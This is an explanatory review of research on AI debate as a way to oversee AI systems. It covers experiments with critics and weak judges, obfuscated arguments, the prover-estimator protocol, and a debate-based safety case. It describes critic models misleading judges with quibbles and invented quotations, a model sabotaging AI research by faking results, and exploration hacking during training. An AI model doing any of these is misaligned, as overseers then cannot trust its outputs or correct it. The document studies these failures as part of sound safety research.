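If critics learn to mislead, it might be safer not to train them. The research group Arcadia Alignment tested this idea without any training. For each question, its researchers generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, and had a weaker model score the resulting debates. They used best-of-N sampling to strengthen each side separately. Drawing ten solutions and keeping the one that scores best imitates a proposer trained to win, and doing the same with critiques imitates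 a trained critic.

Coding solutions selected to please the judge alone won more often but were correct less often. Adding a critic removed this effect. A rebuttal raised accuracy further on coding problems and visual puzzles but lowered it on formal mathematical proofs. Optimising the critic made no measurable difference, although the main tests covered only 28 questions and could have missed a small benefit.

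In DeepMind's preliminary runs, by contrast, training against a fixed critic worked no better than training without a critic, and Kenton and colleagues concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the proposer. The two findings may be compatible. Reinforcement learning can find and reinforce a trick that works on every question, such as posing as the judge, and a fixed critic never learns to respond. Best-of-N sampling treats each question separately, so it cannot discover such a trick.

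An untrained critic can still be useful, but only if the judge can use its help. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of models on code and visual logic puzzles in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. Debate improved the judge's verdicts over consultancy in three pairs and made no difference in two. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's case instead of checking it. Rebuttals produced no measurable improvement.

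*When does debate help a weak judge?* reported gains in five of eight cases after adding mathematics problems. One of the five is doubtful. On mathematics with OpenAI's open models, the judge scored 0.746 with debate, 0.682 with consultancy and 0.750 when it saw only the proposed answer, on a measure that weighs right and wrong answers equally. Debate beat consultancy there only because the consultant's advocacy had lowered the judge's score.

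The critic in these tests could also agree with the proposer. Julian Michael objected that this was not adversarial debate and looked more like "a scaffolded grader", meaning a judge with extra help. The researchers agreed that it was not adversarial. They also suspected that the judge often accepted the critic's opinion, which works well only when the critic is right.

Weaker models may be poor substitutes for people in debate experiments. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 debate claims about unfamiliar technologies. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it, while consultancy did not help. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. People had far more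 room to improve and still ended only a little above chance, so the results do not show that they are better judges. But developers cannot assume that debate rules that help people will also help a model.

### Whether these experiments could reveal an obfuscated argument

In the training experiments, critics repeatedly mislead weak judges with forceful language, quibbles or invented quotations. A more careful judge could dismiss most of these, but not an obfuscated argument, whose errors even the debaters cannot find. Preventing this kind of judge hacking is therefore little evidence that debate can handle obfuscated arguments.

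The problems used in these experiments also give debaters little opportunity to use obfuscated arguments. The debates consist of a solution, a critique and at most a few replies. The debaters don't repeatedly split claims, as those in Barnes and Christiano's experiments did. A critic that cannot find the mistake in a solution can often solve the problem another way and show the judge a different answer. The proposer also has little reason to obfuscate. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the models told to give wrong answers went back to correct ones because that was the easier way to win. Giving a correct answer would not be easier on problems that the proposer cannot solve.

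At its peak, DeepMind's proposer still got about a quarter of the test problems wrong. When the judge accepted a wrong answer, the critic may have found the error but failed to explain it convincingly, or it may have missed the error. The judge's accuracy is the same in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers would have to test whether the critic can identify the faulty step in the wrong solutions the judge accepted.

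Kenton and colleagues came closest to this when they trained the critic separately, using the known answers. The critic learned to classify solutions as correct or incorrect reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth. The researchers suspect that the judge was too inconsistent or too hard to persuade. The critic may also have detected wrong answers without being able to locate the mistakes, and the experiment cannot rule this out.

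Arnesen and colleagues acknowledge that stronger models might learn to use obfuscated arguments. The risk should grow as researchers move to tasks without an answer key, such as open-ended research, where an argument can be long and there may be no other way to reach the answer. For experiments on such tasks, Brown-Cohen and Kenton propose training small models and checking their answers with a more powerful judge that takes no part in the training. That judge might expose obfuscated arguments by finding errors that the small debaters cannot, but a developer training its most capable model would have no stronger judge to use.

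## New rules against unfindable errors, and whether debate can work

By the end of 2020 it was unclear whether any rules would let an honest debater with realistic computing power win. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) found rules that do, but these require one debater to answer a question and write out all the reasoning behind the answer, in steps small enough for a person to check. The other debater points to a step it considers wrong, and the judge rules on that step alone.

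If a correct argument takes T steps, the honest debater needs only slightly more than T steps of computation to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is. A person could therefore give feedback on a long legal contract by reading a few sentences of it. (*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies similarly efficient methods that use one prover and no opponent.)

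Obfuscated arguments don't work under these rules because the first debater writes out every step, and the second debater can go through them all and predict how the judge would rule on each. But writing everything out may be impossible. The follow-up post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a model may answer quickly using shortcuts it learned in training, while a version of the argument that a person could check might be as long as the training data.

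One remedy is to let the debater state the results of its shortcuts and expand only the one its opponent disputes, but this is decomposition again, and the opponent may not know which result to dispute. Barnes and Christiano had illustrated this problem with a number that is the product of two enormous primes. A quick test can show that the number has factors, but neither debater can find them. A dishonest debater can deny that it has any by claiming that there are none below some value X and none above it, and neither debater knows which claim is false.

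The follow-up post suggests letting the second debater set a test problem of the same kind, built around a solution it already knows. If the first debater can't solve it, the judge has reason to doubt that debater's other answers. This works for only some kinds of problem.

### Asking for probabilities instead of errors

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) drops the requirement that the second debater find the error. A prover, Alice, makes the argument, and an estimator, Bob, says how likely its parts are to be true. The rules below come from the corrected version, published in July 2026 after three of the authors found and fixed an error in the main theorem.

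1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the main claim is true. A computer draws "true" or "false" with that probability and pays Alice a small opening reward if the draw matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
3. Alice splits the claim into subclaims, and Bob gives a probability for each combination of true and false subclaims.
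4. The computer draws one combination using Bob's probabilities and works out whether it would make the current claim true. This determines Alice's reward for the round.
5. Alice chooses one subclaim, which becomes the current claim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat.
6. In the last round, a human judge rules on the current claim directly.

Alice's reward for a round is *w* × *s* × (*v* − *p*), where *w* is a weight, and Bob's is the negative of that. *p* is Bob's earlier probability for the claim, and *v* is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if it comes out false. *s* is +1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". Suppose Bob gave a claim a probability of 0.9, but his figures for its parts imply only 0.6. If Alice had said that 0.9 was too high, she gains 0.3 × *w* on average.

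The weight grows by a factor of ρ (rho) each round and reaches 1 in the last round. If Bob lies, he must eventually contradict himself or the judge. Because the weights grow, Alice then gains more than she has lost so far.

The factor ρ also measures how fragile an argument is. A split is ρ-stable if, for every ε and any pattern of errors, the main claim has at most a probability ρε of being wrong when each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4, however many studies there are. If a claim needs all of its subclaims to be true, ρ equals the number of subclaims.

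The theorem has two parts, completeness and soundness. Completeness means that an honest debater can win with a true claim. If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is ρ-stable, she can get an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any Bob, where *d* is the number of times she splits a claim. Under soundness, a dishonest debater cannot win with a false claim. Whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob can hold her average reward to at most *P*/ρ^(d+1) + η, where *P* is the share of questions she answers correctly and η shrinks as Bob uses more computation.

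Soundness doesn't depend on stability. Bob needs only moderately more computation than Alice, as long as she splits each claim into just a few parts. But the proof doesn't provide a way to train Bob, because it builds his strategy by correcting his probabilities wherever Alice could tell them apart from the truth, which requires knowing the true answers.

### The 1,024 claims under the new rules

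In the argument with 1,024 claims, Alice defends a false claim F and splits it ten times, which leaves one false claim that neither debater can find. Under the new rules, Bob, who knows that F is false, gives it a probability of 0. When Alice splits F in two, he says that exactly one half is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This is consistent with his 0 for F, so Alice earns nothing.

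Alice picks one of the halves, which Bob rates at 0.5, and splits it again. Bob rates the new claims at 0.75, the next ones at 0.875, and so on up to 1,023/1,024 after the tenth split. His figures are consistent throughout. If Alice says that the last figure is too low, she gains 1/1,024 in 1,023 debates out of 1,024 and loses 1,023/1,024 in the other. Her average reward is zero, even though Bob never found the error and only had to describe his uncertainty accurately.

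Now suppose that all 1,024 claims are true and that F needs every one. A dishonest Bob can give the same figures, starting with 0 for F. Alice gains 1/1,024 every time, so she comes out ahead, as the theorem guarantees for a ρ of 2. But a single debate looks the same in both cases unless it ends on the false claim. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, training needs on the order of ρ^d debates to get a useful signal, which here is again 1,024.

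A smaller ρ in the scoring would strengthen the signal, but this argument would then not be stable enough. With a ρ of 1.5, Alice would earn about 0.012 against an honest Bob and 0.001 against the dishonest one, so Bob would profit from lying. The protocol can therefore stop Alice from profiting from the obfuscated argument, but it cannot easily reward the honest argument that resembles it.

### Whether the problem is solved or moved

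This was the main disagreement when Brown-Cohen and Irving presented the original version in June 2025. They said stability was necessary for usefulness but not for safety, since a debater gains nothing by lying even when an argument is unstable. Barnes admired the technical work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She had always seen them as a problem of completeness. A judge can get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but the hard part is accepting the honest ones. She did not think the protocol solved the examples in her 2020 report.

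Jacob Pfau replied that most people who knew about the problem had probably not understood it that way, and that the result should be significant news to them. The calculation above supports Barnes's view of her examples. But besides ignoring suspicious arguments, the protocol also gives Alice a reason to look for a stable argument, and she needs to find only one.

It is unknown how often a debater could find a stable argument. Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that one exists whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth, because a few errors then don't change what most of the evidence supports. Someone still has to judge whether the evidence is independent, and Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether people can do this reliably.

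Barnes thought it was easy to find true claims that have no stable argument, though such cases might be rare. One example, which she credits to Christiano, is a model that learns to translate a language without ever seeing translations. It may produce a correct translation without having an argument for it that a person could follow. She also pointed out that the definition of stability used in 2025 excluded any proof that needs every step to be correct. The corrected definition allows such proofs, but the reward for them shrinks quickly as they get longer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check the mathematical parts of an argument and using debate for the rest.

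Another commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the guarantee requires Bob to know what Alice knows, which is plausible if they are copies of one model. If Alice is much stronger than Bob or very different from him, Irving expects her to find arguments that Bob cannot defend against.

A different approach would be to work out when obfuscation is possible. In a separate comment, Barnes noted that an obfuscated argument has to spread the chance of error over many small claims. This is easy with prime factors but may often be hard, and researchers might be able to tell when it is hard. She suggested trying to build an obfuscated argument about a test for primes to see what makes it difficult. Knowledge that a model has absorbed from many examples remains a difficult case, although she thought that even there a lie might soon lead to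 a contradiction.

### A first attempt to train a prover and an estimator

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to play both prover and estimator, using multiple-choice questions about long stories. The prover split the claim that a given answer was correct into parts, the estimator rated the parts, and a stronger model ruled on the final claim. They trained the estimator after every batch of debates to bring its probabilities closer to the stronger model's verdicts, and the prover by reinforcement learning after every fifth batch.

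Neither the prover nor the estimator learned much. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover hardly changed from its starting model, and its average reward was mostly negative. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator rated everything near 0.5 even though it had access to the story.

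Guan and Hou say this does not refute the protocol, but they call the failure structural rather than a result of scale. The experiment cannot establish that the failure is structural. A prover that cannot split a claim sensibly never really plays the game, and training the largest model for 120 rounds took four days. The estimator also learned from verdicts on the subclaims, whereas in the theory Bob's reward is the opposite of Alice's. The debates were shallow, and Guan and Hou did not test obfuscated arguments. The result shows that small models don't learn the protocol easily, which is a practical obstacle but weak evidence about what capable models would do.

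### What a safety case would need

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), written at the UK AI Security Institute, sets out what else would have to be true for a developer to rely on debate. In its scenario, an AI company uses a slightly superhuman model to do AI research, and the danger is that the model sabotages the work, for example by faking results. The model works in an isolated data centre for perhaps 12 hours and sends back a paper, then the developers reset the data centre. The safety case rests on four premises.

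**The model needs to have learned to play the debate game well**, meaning that training has brought both debaters close to their best strategies. The theorem on prover-estimator debate shows that suitable strategies exist, and training studies show that models can get better at short debates, but neither shows that training reaches the right strategies. DeepMind's critic models, for example, learned to overstate flaws and quibble. A model might also deliberately avoid strategies that training would reinforce, which researchers call exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to rule this out, and call it a major gap.

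**Playing well means giving correct answers.** A debate follows only one path through an argument, so its result has to match what judges would decide if they examined every path. The main threat to this match is obfuscated arguments, and the new theorem removes that threat only for stable arguments. Buhl and colleagues left the space for evidence of stability blank. They also point out that prover-estimator debate has no cross-examination, so a debater could again use one term in two senses, as in the iceberg debate.

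This premise also requires good judges. Random mistakes should average out in training, but a model can learn to exploit systematic ones, as in judge hacking. The studies with people offer some support, since debate usually helped judges who could not read the story. Buhl and colleagues noted in 2025 that debate had not shown the same benefit for judges who had the same information as the debaters. Elasky and colleagues have since found improvements for such judges, but only when the judges were models above a certain level of ability.

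**The model stays honest while in use.** The developers would continue to hold debates about its answers and actions and train it on the results. Neither the human studies nor the training studies tested this.

One premise is that **a few errors cannot cause a disaster**. To support it, the developers would have to show that sabotage takes more bad actions than the model could get away with before the next reset. They would also run several debates on the finished paper and use it only if it passed every one. The evidence would have to come from studying possible attacks and measuring the model's error rate, and experiments on debate accuracy do neither. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the premise probably fails for the most dangerous superhuman systems, where a single error could be catastrophic.

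They conclude that the argument is "not strong with current techniques" but hope that better ones could make it much stronger. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) raises a broader objection to safety cases for AI alignment. Engineers in established safety-critical industries use a safety case to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life, whereas AI researchers have tended to present one after development to justify deployment. Writing the debate sketch before the techniques exist exposes the missing evidence early, but it does not replace that process.

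### Judgements of debate's prospects

Barnes and Christiano had once hoped that debate could verify anything a model knows, as long as there is an argument for it, of any length, in which a person can understand each step. In December 2020 they called this hope "overly optimistic". They wrote that experts can be justifiably 90% confident of far more things than they could prove to a layperson with 90% confidence in a reasonable time.

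In 2021, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo responded to Barnes and Christiano's report in an essay that called debate probably the most exciting direction in safety research, though he had been less impressed when he first read about it. He argued in part that an AI system that only answers questions would still be useful for the most important purposes, even if systems that act on their own were worth more commercially. This is a reason to want debate to work, but it doesn't reduce the difficulty that Barnes and Christiano had found.

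Irving, who has worked on debate longest, told Reed in August 2026, "We don't have a good solution to this problem." The corrected theorem, which he co-authored, had appeared the month before. He said the problem could affect any method of scalable oversight, including amplification and constitutional AI, in which a model criticises its own answers using written principles. He was not certain these methods would run into it once models surpass human supervisors, but he thought there was a good chance.

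He also said that today's models cannot sustain the kind of debate that would test this. People can argue for hours and make hundreds of points, but models lose accuracy after a couple of exchanges.
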